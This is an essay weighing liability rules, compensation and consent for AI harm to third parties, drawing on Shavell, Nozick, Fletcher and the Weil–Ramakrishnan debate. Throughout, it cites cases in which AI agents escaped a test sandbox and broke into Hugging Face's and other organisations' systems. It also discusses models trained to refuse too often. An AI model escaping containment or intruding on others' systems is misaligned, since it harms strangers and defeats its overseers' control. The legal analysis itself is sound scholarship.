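*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the usual economic model of accidents, which assumes that damages equal harm. In practice, a developer may expect to pay much less.

Courts tend to compensate losses that victims can prove, using evidence such as repair bills and market prices. Hugging Face could show invoices from its forensic specialists. A user who spent an evening replacing access tokens, or who is upset that strangers have a private file, has less proof of loss. Where damages depend on lost earnings, courts award less for an injury to a poor person than for the same injury to a rich one, even if both suffer equally.

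Many victims never sue. A loss of $40 is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people, can make small claims worth bringing, but someone still has to notice the harm. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

Even a victim who notices the harm may not be able to show who caused it, as Hugging Face at first could not. The problem is worse if several developers' systems contribute to the same harm, for example by flooding a small online forum with automated traffic. In *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, Cooter and Porat discuss factories whose individual emissions an agency cannot prove. They propose that the agency set a target for total pollution and make each factory liable for all the pollution above it. Each factory then has a strong reason to help meet the target, and none of them pays if they succeed.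 The scheme requires a known group of polluters and a measurable total. A forum owner can count the traffic but may not know which developers to include.

These shortfalls multiply. Suppose courts award 80 per cent of the true loss, half the losses lead to a claim, and half of those claims succeed. The developer expects to pay 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of the harm. With harm of 40, it expects to pay 8 and goes ahead whenever *b* is above 8. The average gain is about 12.9, well below 18 but still better than under a ban or no liability at all.

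The result is very different if the expected harm is 80:

| Rule | Average gain if harm is 40 | Average gain if harm is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Free pass | 10 | −30 |
| Full liability | 18 | 2 |
| Liability for a fifth of the harm | 12.9 | −18.5 |

With harm of 80, full liability is only slightly better than a ban, because few deployments are worth running. Liability for a fifth of the harm is much worse than a ban, because the developer goes ahead whenever *b* is above 16. Damages would have to exceed 60, three-quarters of the harm, to do better than a ban. With harm of 40, even very low damages would beat a ban, because the average deployment is worthwhile anyway. The more harmful a deployment is compared with its likely benefits, the more accurate damages have to be for payment to be the better rule.

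A court could correct the shortfall by multiplying damages by five in the cases that succeed. But it would need to know how much harm goes uncompensated, and nobody has good figures on that for AI.

For AI deployments, the premise that damages roughly equal harm is the weakest of the four. It is reasonable when one company with good security logs suffers an expensive break-in and the developer admits responsibility, but doubtful for copied files, small losses spread over many people and harm that victims cannot trace. A liability rule may still be the best choice for a deployment with modest risks because, in the model, damages can fall far short of harm without justifying a ban when the harm is low. For a dangerous deployment with modest benefits, the same shortfalls would favour a ban even if the developer could afford any award.

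### Why the law protects possessions differently

Kaplow and Shavell's argument for payment instead of permission makes an exception for tangible things, so they would not replace the law of theft with a list of prices. *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, by Ayres and Goldbart, examines the two reasons for this exception. One is that several people may want to take the same thing. Suppose courts award $10,000 for any stolen car. If a car is worth $15,000 to its owner and to most other people, anyone can profit by taking it. The owner can take it back on the same terms, and then someone else can take it again. Everyone ends up spending money on locks and chases.

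The other reason is that owners and takers usually value the same features. The earlier example assumed that harm was unrelated to the developer's benefit, but a car that is valuable to its owner is usually valuable to a thief. Takers will therefore pick the things that a court's average price undervalues most. Suppose the data on a server is always worth 20 per cent more to its owner than to an intruder, and its value to the intruder is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $100,000. The owner's average loss from a break-in is then $60,000. Every break-in costs the owner more than the intruder gains, so a ban that prevents them all results in a net loss of 0. If a court instead charges $60,000 each time, intruders will break in whenever the data is worth more than that to them. In those cases, the data is worth an average of $80,000 to the intruder and $96,000 to the owner, a net loss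 of $16,000. Since this happens 40 per cent of the time, the average net loss across all cases is $6,400.

Ayres and Goldbart reply that enlightened courts can adjust the damages so that only worthwhile takings happen. They say Kaplow and Shavell compared good property rules with badly designed liability rules. *Correlated values in the theory of property and liability rules* also defends liability rules for such cases, but grants that they are hard to implement. In the server example, a price above $100,000 would stop every break-in. But a price that nobody would pay has the same effect as a prohibition, and a court needs to know a lot about the values on both sides to find it.

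Henry Smith, a property scholar, defends property rules by arguing that they require less information. An owner who can keep people out does not have to list every possible use of a possession or persuade a judge what each use is worth. For example, a platform that can forbid access to its servers does not have to explain the value of every file on them. A liability rule makes officials estimate these values, and takers who know more than the officials will look for things the officials have undervalued.

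Other writers doubt that the law protects property as strongly as this suggests. *Who Owns What?* argues that most productive property has only liability-rule protection, and that weak rights often make exchange easier while strong rights often encourage investment. *Property Rights and Liability Rules* also considers what people do before any conflict arises. In its example of a factory that may pollute a river upstream of a resort, the law affects what each owner builds. By the same logic, a platform that expected to receive low damages would spend more on guarding its servers or keep less of value on them, while one that expected full damages might guard them too little.

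AI agents make the line between accidents and takings harder to draw. As Rose observes, accident law is the unstated example behind much of the theory of liability rules, and a careless driver does not choose the most valuable car to hit. OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target, but its agents did, because they inferred that it had the answers they were searching for. If agents look for valuable data, the damage will tend to fall on those with the most to lose, as it does with theft. A court can allow for this by awarding the victim's actual loss instead of an average. That works for rebuilt servers, but for private data the court must again guess a value that only the owner knows. Copying also worsens the problem of repeated takings, because the data is still there for the next agent to take.

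## Consent: whether compensation can justify imposing a risk

Even if a developer pays for all the harm it causes, the people it put at risk may object that they never consented. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether compensation can make up for the lack of consent. Most of their examples predate AI and involve storms, empty cabins, aeroplanes and vaccines.

### Nozick on crossing boundaries

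Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes each person's rights as a boundary. He asks why crossing it should be forbidden if the victim is compensated, and why crossing it should be allowed without the victim's consent. He defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened.

One of Nozick's objections to letting people impose risks without consent, as long as they pay compensation, is that the buyer always gets the best possible price. In the earlier example, a test is worth $70 million to a developer and exposes a million people to an expected loss of $40 each. If they could all bargain with the developer, they would get between $40 and $70 each. Full compensation gives them an average of $40, the least they would have accepted, and leaves the developer with the other $30 million. Nozick knew of no acceptable theory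 of a fair price, but he saw no reason why the buyer should always do this well. A court could try to award what the parties would have agreed on, which he called market compensation, but he thought the best way to find that figure was to let them negotiate.

This is a weaker argument for prohibition than it seems. If third parties get too small a share, a court could order the developer to pay them more, say $55 each. That figure would be arbitrary, but so is $40, and a ban would give them nothing.

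Nozick's argument from fear is harder to answer with a larger payment. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger warns the same person that he might break their arm next month, and would pay $2,000 if he did, that person will spend the month afraid. An attacker could compensate his victim, but a system that permitted paid assaults would also frighten many people who were never attacked, and they would get no compensation. Nozick therefore thought the public had an interest in forbidding such acts. He did not think people would feel the same dread if they knew that someone might take their car and pay for the loss and inconvenience.

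For a company, a break-in that requires a week of forensic work is probably closer to the car example. Health records are different, because people may fear humiliation even when they know they will be compensated, as Nozick notes. OpenAI's agent apparently did not read patient files, but one that did could expose patients to that humiliation. Keeping the intrusions secret would not help much, because people who know that the law permits them will worry about the ones they have not heard of.

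Nozick admits that this fear is puzzling, because it is unclear what there is to fear if the payment leaves a person no worse off. He answers that people fear one part of the package of injury and payment, such as the pain, whatever they think of the whole. He also concedes that people who grew up among random assaults might get used to them, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason for forbidding assault. People might also get used to AI break-ins, but that would be a poor reason to start allowing them.

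Some of his other objections do not depend on fear. Allowing people to cross others' boundaries as long as they pay compensation uses people as means and lets others upset their plans arbitrarily. The person who crosses the boundary may also prove unable to pay. And if no payment can make up for an injury, a rule that allows the act only with full compensation in effect forbids it.

Yet Nozick would not forbid every boundary crossing without consent. If the law punished accidents, nobody could be sure of avoiding punishment. And when nobody can identify or reach the potential victims except at enormous cost, he would sometimes allow an act that frightens no one, brings great benefits and comes with compensation afterwards. He rejects the more permissive economic rule, which allows an act if asking first would cost even slightly more than paying later. But he never says how great the benefits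 must be, and he admits that his standard is of little help unless society has some way of deciding, whereas OpenAI decided for itself that the benefits of ExploitGym were great enough.

### Compensating people for a ban

Nozick thought that a ban could also create a duty to compensate. Someone with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, but other people may want to forbid it for their own safety. In a society that depends on cars, the ban seriously disadvantages that person, so Nozick thought the people it makes safer should compensate them, for example by paying for taxis. His principle of compensation applies when a ban on a merely risky act disadvantages someone compared with the normal situation, not whenever a ban loses someone money. People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them owe him nothing, and neither do people who stop a manufacturer from using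 an unusually dangerous process when it has other ways to make a profit.

A frontier developer resembles the manufacturer. If a government forbade one type of test, the company would lose its preferred option but keep other profitable ones. Under Nozick's principle, taxpayers would not have to compensate the company, whereas under Calabresi and Melamed's rule four they would. A blind person who relied on a banned AI system to read letters would be more like the epileptic and would have a claim to some replacement.

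The principle is hard to apply because people can describe the same activity in different ways. Nozick observes that Russian roulette is a dangerous way of having fun, and other people are allowed to have fun. A developer could likewise call a hazardous test ordinary software engineering. Nozick admits that he has not worked out the details.

Nozick's discussion is also relevant to the platform that pays a developer not to break in. He compares such deals to a protection racket, because the buyer ends up no better off than if the seller had nothing to do with the buyer at all. The platform's willingness to pay would show that it feared the break-in, but not that it gained from the deal.

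### A storm in Duluth and an empty cabin

Sometimes a person may take or damage someone else's property without asking. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a steamship that finished unloading at a dock in Duluth in November 1905, in winds of 50 miles an hour. No tug would tow the ship out, so the crew kept it tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore or broke. Waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage.

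The court found that the crew had shown good judgement but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, the owner would have owed nothing. The court gave the example of a starving man, who does no moral wrong by taking food but must pay for it when he can. Judge Lewis, dissenting with one colleague, thought the damage was an unavoidable accident and that a dock owner who contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. His argument depends on a contract, which a third party does not have.

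Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a backpacker caught in a sudden blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker is justified but owes the owner compensation. He infers that the owner still had his property right during the storm, because otherwise the hiker might owe him sympathy or charity but hardly compensation. Feinberg borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which means acting against it, and violating a right, which means acting against it wrongly. In these terms, the hiker infringed the owner's right but did not violate it.

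In these cases, the emergency makes the taking permissible and the taker then owes payment, so they don't show that a company may impose a risk just because it is willing to pay. A penniless hiker could break in to escape the blizzard, but one who merely wanted a weekend in the mountains would wrong the owner even if he left plenty of cash. OpenAI was in no such emergency when it launched ExploitGym, and it could have waited until the sandbox was more secure. A developer's best argument from necessity is that it runs such tests to prevent a disaster, but much of the danger comes from models that the developer chose to build.

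Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, argues that philosophers have read far too much into the case. He thinks someone who destroys property to save a life owes nothing, and that a private person has no right to destroy someone else's property to save his own property. He notes that nothing in the judges' opinions suggests the crew were in danger. An AI developer would have an even weaker justification on Christie's view than on Feinberg's, because it could not justify damaging a stranger's servers to protect its own business, even if it paid for the damage.

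The argument is harder still to defend when someone dies. Feinberg retells Thomson's example of an attacker who has tied a child to the front of a tank. The attacker's target can save himself only by blowing up the tank, killing the child. Feinberg thinks the target is permitted to do this, but would then have a strong obligation to set things straight "somehow" with the child's parents. Money might help the parents, but full compensation would have to leave the child no worse off, which money could not do.

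### A right not to be put at risk

The crew in Duluth could see that they were damaging the dock, whereas an AI developer usually imposes only a chance of harm. If nothing goes wrong, it is less obvious that the developer has done anything to anyone. But someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger has surely wronged the stranger, even if the chamber is empty. David McCarthy and John Oberdiek, both cited in Steigleder's *Risk and Rights*, have defended a right not to be put at risk.

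A strict right of that kind would forbid driving. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that human society would be impossible if nobody could do anything that carried a small risk of violating a prohibition. The right could apply only above a certain probability of harm, but nobody has found a credible way to choose that threshold, and it would be odd to choose one without considering the activity's benefits. Nozick also failed to find a principled threshold. He noticed that running trains may be as dangerous to a passer-by as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun, yet people allow trains because they think them valuable enough.

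On Nozick's account, society can forbid a risky act, allow it if the person responsible pays those actually harmed, or allow it if that person pays everyone exposed to the risk. Paying everyone makes most sense if the risk is itself an injury, and the people exposed could pool the money to compensate those who are harmed. But pricing every small risk people impose on one another would be expensive. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a simpler exchange, in which everyone may impose normal risks on others in return for bearing theirs. Nozick thought this would be cheaper but less fair, since a child who dies in an accident, for example, never gets a comparable benefit from being free to impose risks.

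Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, proposes a similar exchange, in which everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but a fair system of risk-taking can override that right if the system works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, since even people who never drive depend on ambulances and delivery vans. Forced roulette fails because its victims get nothing from it. Hansson's account explains the difference without a cut-off probability. Its weakness is that people who disagree about a risk will often disagree about whether the system is fair.

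*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher 1972) uses reciprocity of risk to decide who should pay after an accident. Under this test, victims have a right to recover if the risk that injured them was greater in degree and different in order from any risk they imposed on the defendant. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do not endanger the pilot, so they can recover if the plane hits them. Two pilots flying near each other impose similar risks, so neither can recover merely because they collide. Reciprocity would also explain why strict liability covers a pet tiger but not an ordinary pet, since the risks from ordinary pets roughly cancel out between neighbours. In the Duluth case, the ship endangered the dock far more than the dock endangered the ship, whereas two ships tied to the same buoy would have imposed similar risks on each other.

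Fletcher ignores the social value of the activity when he decides whether the victim has a right to recover. An airline whose plane wrecks a house must pay for it, even though air travel is useful. But he does not conclude that courts should ground the planes. Many of his examples involve reasonable risks that a court would not stop with an injunction.

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity as such. He thinks two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. In the Hugging Face case, these mostly lead to the same conclusion as Fletcher's criterion. OpenAI could have sealed its sandbox better, and it ran the test for its own purposes. Hugging Face did not know about the test, although it might have fixed the flaws in its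 own software earlier. The two theories would lead to different conclusions if a pilot flying medicine to a remote village crashed into one of its houses, because the villagers impose no comparable risk on the pilot but get most of the benefit.

### Before and after the outcome

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, whether an act is permissible depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare individual people's objections and do not add them up, so a million headaches do not outweigh one death. They disagree about when to assess objections to risky acts. On the ex ante view, objections depend on each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and on the ex post view, they depend on how people actually end up.

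Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (2026) discusses a kind of case that supports this view. Everyone will lose a finger to a disease unless they take a vaccine that carries a small risk of death. If the risk is small enough, vaccination is in everyone's interest, so the ex ante view supports it regardless of the number of people. In a large population, though, somebody will almost certainly die. On the ex post view, that person's objection is stronger than anyone's objection to losing a finger, which seems to rule out the vaccine and perhaps driving as well.

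The ex ante view looks much worse if we change the example slightly, so that the vaccine is certain to kill anyone with gene X and safe for everyone else. Exactly ten people in a population of a million have the gene, but nobody knows who they are. Each person's risk appears to be one in 100,000, so the ex ante view still recommends the vaccine. If someone found out the ten names, the view would forbid vaccinating the whole population, although the same ten people would die. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and favours an ex post approach. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints by the objective risk they face, rather than by the risk estimated from what anyone knows. The ten carriers would then keep their full objection, because the vaccine is certain to kill them.

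Some AI risks resemble the gene example. One of Anthropic's models broke into a system after scanning thousands of others, and that system was presumably already weak. Before the scan, someone could have said that each target faced only a small risk. For the owner of the vulnerable system, the risk would have looked small mostly because nobody had checked that system for weaknesses.

According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the ex ante view also cannot explain why the victims of beneficial but risky practices ought to receive compensation. If taking a risk was in everyone's interest beforehand, a person who is later harmed seems to have no complaint that compensation could address. A theory that readily lets a developer proceed therefore gives the developer little moral reason to compensate the people harmed.

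### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose an AI system exposes each of 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the risks are independent, as they might be if the system occasionally gave someone fatal medical advice, the death toll will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300. If the risks are perfectly correlated, each person still faces the same risk, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does.

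| View | Does it treat the two cases alike? |
|---|---|
| Count expected deaths | Yes, 8,000 in each |
| Ex ante contractualism | Yes, if people care only about their own survival |
| Ex post contractualism, with objections discounted by the chance that somebody dies | No, it objects far more to the independent risks |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Yes, if both systems offer people the same advantages |
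| Pay those whom the system harms | No, because if everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or be paid |
| Pay everyone exposed, in advance | Yes, if everyone would accept the same amount in both cases |

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that professional risk analysts often multiply the probability of an unwanted event by a measure of how bad it is. Suppose one policy carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people together, and another exposes each person to a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill about 8,000 people on average. The analysts' method treats the two policies alike only if 8 billion deaths together are exactly a million times as bad as 8,000. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations will think the shared risk is worse. The ex ante view, which judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand, can support the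 same conclusion. A parent may be much more afraid of dying along with her children than of dying while they live on, even if her own chance of death is the same.

The version of the ex post view in the table gives the strangest result. It discounts an objection by the chance that anyone dies. If the risks are independent, someone is virtually certain to die, so that person's objection counts in full. If everyone would live or die together, the chance of any death is one in a million, so the objection counts for a millionth as much. Because the view does not add up objections, 8 billion deaths weigh no more than one. A gamble with everyone's life is therefore a million times less objectionable on this view than the 8,000 scattered deaths, which is a good reason not to use it for catastrophic risks. Without the discount, the view would rule out both, along with ordinary activities such as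 driving.

The objective-risk version offers little help if the danger lies in a model that the developer has already trained. "One in a million" may then be the developer's estimate of the chance that the model has a fatal flaw. The objective risk is already 100% if the model has a flaw that is certain to kill everyone, and may be zero if it does not. The developer cannot tell which is the case.

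Nozick suggests that people could benefit from compensation for their own death by selling the right to it to a company while they are alive. This could work if the risks were independent, because the company would collect on about 8,000 deaths. If everyone died at once, no one would be left to collect, so the right would be worthless from the start. The developer could still pay everyone in advance. At $10 each, that would cost $80 billion whether or not the risks were independent, and people could spend the money while they were alive. But some people would refuse $10, or any amount, and the developer would be imposing the risk on them anyway.

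### Reciprocity, shared gains and votes

AI developers and third parties rarely impose similar risks on each other. Hugging Face was not running experiments that might break into OpenAI, so it resembled the homeowner under the flight path. Two developers testing similar agents on the open internet would be more like the two pilots. The risks from everyday AI assistants may also become reciprocal if most people use one and each assistant sometimes takes another person's place on a waiting list.

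The risks from testing the most powerful models are unlikely to become reciprocal, because only a few companies can run such tests. A catastrophic risk is not reciprocal even if the developer's own staff would also die, because they would have created the danger and the other people at risk would have imposed nothing comparable on them.

Third parties may still share in the gains from AI through cheaper goods or better medicines. But Hansson's test requires the system to work to the advantage of the person exposed, so a large average gain is not enough. A farmer who never goes online may face the same catastrophic risk as a software company and get very little in return. Even people who gain a great deal need not accept every risk that comes with AI. Hugging Face's business depends on AI models, but that did not oblige it to accept a leaky sandbox, because a more secure one would probably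 have preserved most of the benefit.

Nozick found no body with the authority to decide which risks are valuable enough to allow. A democratic vote could supply that authority. It would not amount to individual consent, but it carries much more moral weight if the voters share the risks and the gains, as they do when they set speed limits for roads they all use, than if a majority approves a test that endangers only a minority. If the risk falls on all 8 billion people, even a vote in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, would represent only about one in 25 of them. Campaigners who want to ban the most powerful AI until the public supports it would also have to specify which public's support is required.

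Even if a fair vote approved an AI test, it would not settle who pays for the damage. The Minnesota court observed that the government may have to take private property out of public necessity, but must still compensate the owner. Similarly, an AI developer could have permission to run a test, as the hiker had reason to enter the cabin, and still owe compensation to the people whose property the test damaged.

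## Negligence or strict liability for AI harm to third parties

Making AI developers liable for harm also requires choosing between negligence, which excuses careful developers, and strict liability, which does not. A developer whose carelessness is easy to prove pays under either rule. The choice matters when harm occurs even though the developer took all the care a court would require, or when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular mistake.

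### Care and activity levels

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something (the level of care) and whether and how much they do it (the level of activity). Both affect how much harm they do. A driver, for example, chooses how fast to drive and how many miles to cover. Similarly, an AI developer chooses how securely to isolate a test and how many tests to run.

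Suppose a test run has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $100 million breach of other people's systems, and a $2 million precaution would cut the chance to 1 per cent. The precaution is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. Under strict liability, the developer buys it because the precaution and the remaining expected damages total $3 million, which is less than the $5 million it would otherwise expect to pay. Under negligence, the developer also buys it, because a court would call the omission careless, while a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing even if a breach happened.

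Both rules produce the same level of care, but the remaining $1 million of expected harm falls on third parties under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. If the run is worth $2.5 million to the developer before it pays for the precaution, it is worth $0.5 million afterwards. The developer therefore goes ahead under negligence, although the expected harm to third parties is twice its gain, but cancels the run under strict liability because it would expect to lose $0.5 million.

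Cancelling the run is right only if nobody else gains from it. Suppose the run reveals a flaw in widely used software, and fixing it is worth $3 million to other people, who pay the developer nothing. The run is then worth doing, but the developer would still cancel it under strict liability.

| Run | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability | Total gain to everyone |
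|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $2.5m to the developer, nothing to others | $0.5m | −$0.5m | −$0.5m |
| Worth $2.5m to the developer, $3m to others | $0.5m | −$0.5m | $2.5m |
| Worth $1.5m to the developer, $3m to others | −$0.5m | −$1.5m | $1.5m |

Neither rule makes the developer consider what other people gain. Negligence leads to the right result in the second run only because it excuses the developer from paying for $1 million of harm, which works like a $1 million subsidy. The subsidy is the same when nobody else benefits, as in the first run, and it is too small to make the third worthwhile for the developer.

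Strict liability has another advantage if a developer can find precautions that no court would think to require. Suppose $300,000 of research would cut the remaining risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and so prevent $500,000 of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would pay for the research, but under a negligence rule a developer that already takes reasonable care would gain nothing from it.

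Shavell also found that no liability rule gives both injurers and victims the right incentives for both care and activity. Victims who are fully compensated whatever happens have less reason to limit their own exposure. This is a minor objection to strict liability when the victims have no connection to an AI test. Hugging Face could have fixed its software flaws sooner, and a court can reduce a careless victim's damages, but it would make little sense to want fewer people using the internet so that agents have fewer targets.

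### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already apply strict liability to some activities, partly because of *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to seal old mine shafts beneath it. Water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. The Lords confined the rule to what they called non-natural uses of land.

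American courts often look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under its section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not "of common usage". Blasting with dynamite qualifies. Driving kills far more people but is excluded because almost everyone does it.

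The older Restatement (Second) treated common usage as one of six factors for a court to weigh, but the newer version makes it an absolute bar to strict liability. Fletcher's idea of reciprocity helps explain the bar, since drivers, for example, impose similar risks on one another. The bar makes less sense in Shavell's terms, because people can also do too much of a common activity. Shavell argued in 2018 that restricting strict liability to uncommon activities is a mistake.

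The Uniform Aeronautics Act of 1922, a model law that many American states adopted, made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, so they had to pay even if no one had been careless. People on the ground could hardly prove what had gone wrong in the cockpit. As flying became safer and more familiar, many states returned to negligence. Aviation grew under both rules, but ground damage was a small part of the cost of flying, so this history is weak evidence of how strict liability for all third-party harm would affect AI.

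Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models clearly falls outside common usage, because it takes enormous computing resources. He thinks a court would mainly have to decide whether these activities create a highly significant risk despite reasonable care. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the common-usage condition to become a serious obstacle to strict liability as more developers, including some outside the United States, build models with dangerous abilities.

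It is also unclear whether a court deciding if an AI activity is common should count the developers or the people their systems reach. The Restatement's commentary treats electricity transmission as common even where a single company does it, because the wires run to most buildings. A court could treat AI assistants the same way, but the comparison is much weaker for an internal prototype that a few hundred employees use to practise break-ins.

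Even if a court found such tests abnormally dangerous, strict liability under section 20 would cover only physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to property. An agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators would cause physical harm, but one that copied a user's private files might not. A legislature could write a broader rule.

### Gains that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence should be the main basis of liability for the most capable AI models. He and Weil have disagreed about this since 2024, when Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* responded to an article by Ramakrishnan and two colleagues. Weil made most of his replies in that exchange, before Ramakrishnan published his full argument.

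Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, listed in the second row of the table, is that it makes developers bear all the costs of their systems although other people receive many of the benefits. He thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose models, which are useful in so many fields that their developers cannot charge for all the benefits. He also points to vaccines. Liability has probably driven some of them off the market.

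Liability can also change how a model behaves once it is on sale. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Under strict liability, the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, so it will train the model to refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the information was unjustified, which brings its interests closer to everyone else's.

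Weil answers that an activity's benefits to others do not generally justify letting the people doing it impose its risks on others. If AI work benefits the public, the government can reward it directly through grants, tax credits or prizes, as Congress already does. He adds that if developers can make their systems much safer without losing much of the benefit, the threat of liability will mostly push them to do so. In his view, excusing them from liability is a poorly targeted subsidy because it rewards them for the risks they leave in place.

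Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem. In the example, a developer with an unconditional $3 million grant would still cancel the run, because its expected damages of $1 million would exceed its gain of $0.5 million. The grant would have to depend on carrying out that particular run, or on giving that particular answer about medicine. Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could administer such precise payments, and he seems right about individual answers. It would be easier to pay for a recognisable project, such as a search for flaws in hospital software.

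Many of his best examples also involve harm to users, such as a patient given a wrong diagnosis. Users get much of a model's benefit, and a developer can warn them or limit what it offers them, whereas third parties may get no benefit and no warning. His argument still applies when the same ability helps one person and endangers another, as when a model writes code that a user could turn against a stranger. But it does little to justify a developer saving money on a sandbox, because strangers gain almost nothing from a leak.

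Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside what developer and victim owe each other as a matter of justice, partly because he thinks preventing enormous harms may matter more. That leaves out a strong argument for strict liability. The Duluth shipowner had to pay for the damage to the dock even though his crew had acted sensibly. Similarly, a test worth running for everyone's sake can still harm one company. Under negligence, that company would bear the loss if the developer had been careful, while the public enjoyed the benefits of the test.

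### Misuse by other people

A developer that had to pay for every harm its model helped cause would often be paying for other people's wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the money in it. A model that helps people send email faster might similarly help someone spread malware. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay in such cases merely for releasing the model.

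Weil and others favour strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Under the usual American rule, it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Teaching someone to program would not count as such an activity, but designing a new pathogen might. Weil and the others therefore need not support strict liability when a beginner whom an AI taught to program commits theft.

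Ramakrishnan objects to this narrower rule too. Courts have generally refused to impose it on people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. According to the Restatement's commentary, the danger of guns comes from their improper use, not their sale. He also doubts that courts could draw a clear line between ordinary and abnormally dangerous abilities. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but a system that finds flaws in complicated software, or only in simple software, is harder to classify. He thinks any sensible line would depend on how much risk each ability creates and how good the reasons are for releasing it, which courts would already consider under negligence.

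A model that finds software flaws can also help the people who fix them. Once many such models are available, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would then discourage useful releases, but nobody knows yet whether defenders or attackers will benefit more.

Weil accepts that liability for misuse has limits. He thinks a court could plausibly make Meta pay if terrorists used a modified version of one of its openly released models to build a biological weapon. But he thinks Meta's connection with the harm would be too remote for liability if the release helped Chinese developers catch up and the competition led OpenAI to release something dangerous too soon.

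Negligence seems the better rule for most misuse, because the developer is only one of many people who made the crime possible. But in the July attack, OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems for its own purposes, and no criminal intervened between it and Hugging Face, which makes the case closer to blasting than to selling dynamite. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) gives another reason to hold the developer liable: the businesses using a model can do less to prevent harm as it becomes more autonomous.

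### Proving carelessness

Under strict liability, a victim has to show that the developer's system caused the harm. Under negligence, the victim must also show that the developer was careless and that proper care would have prevented the harm. If the developer carelessly skipped a safety test, for example, the victim must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or not released it. Weil argues that this may be difficult, because nobody can trace a model's behaviour through its internal workings.

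These difficulties can reduce care as well as compensation. Suppose the developer in the first example considers skipping the $2 million precaution. If it does, and a breach follows, victims have an 80 per cent chance of showing that its system was responsible, then a 70 per cent chance of proving carelessness, and then a 70 per cent chance of proving that the carelessness mattered. Their overall chance of success is about 39 per cent, which makes the developer's expected damages $1.96 million. That is slightly less than the precaution costs, so the developer saves money by skipping it. Under strict liability, skipping the precaution would cost the developer an expected $4 million, and taking it would cost $2.8 million.

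Ramakrishnan proposes making negligence easier to prove, building on an old legal rule called res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself". In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by who could not explain how it had happened. The court allowed the claim because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless. Under Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction doctrine, a victim could similarly ask a jury to infer carelessness from the fact that a model had plainly gone wrong.

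He suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, whether it violated society's clear expectations of safety, or whether it acted against its developer's specific intentions. In the milder version of the doctrine, a jury may find the developer careless based on the malfunction alone. In the stronger version, the jury must do so unless the developer shows that it took reasonable care.

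The July break-in would easily fit the first definition, since breaking into a stranger's servers is a crime. Hugging Face would not have to work out which of OpenAI's controls had failed. OpenAI could still argue that it had been careful and that nobody knew of the flaw its agents used to get out. In the numerical example, if the doctrine raised the chance of proving carelessness from 70 to 95 per cent, the expected damages for skipping the precaution would rise to $2.66 million, and the precaution would be worth buying.

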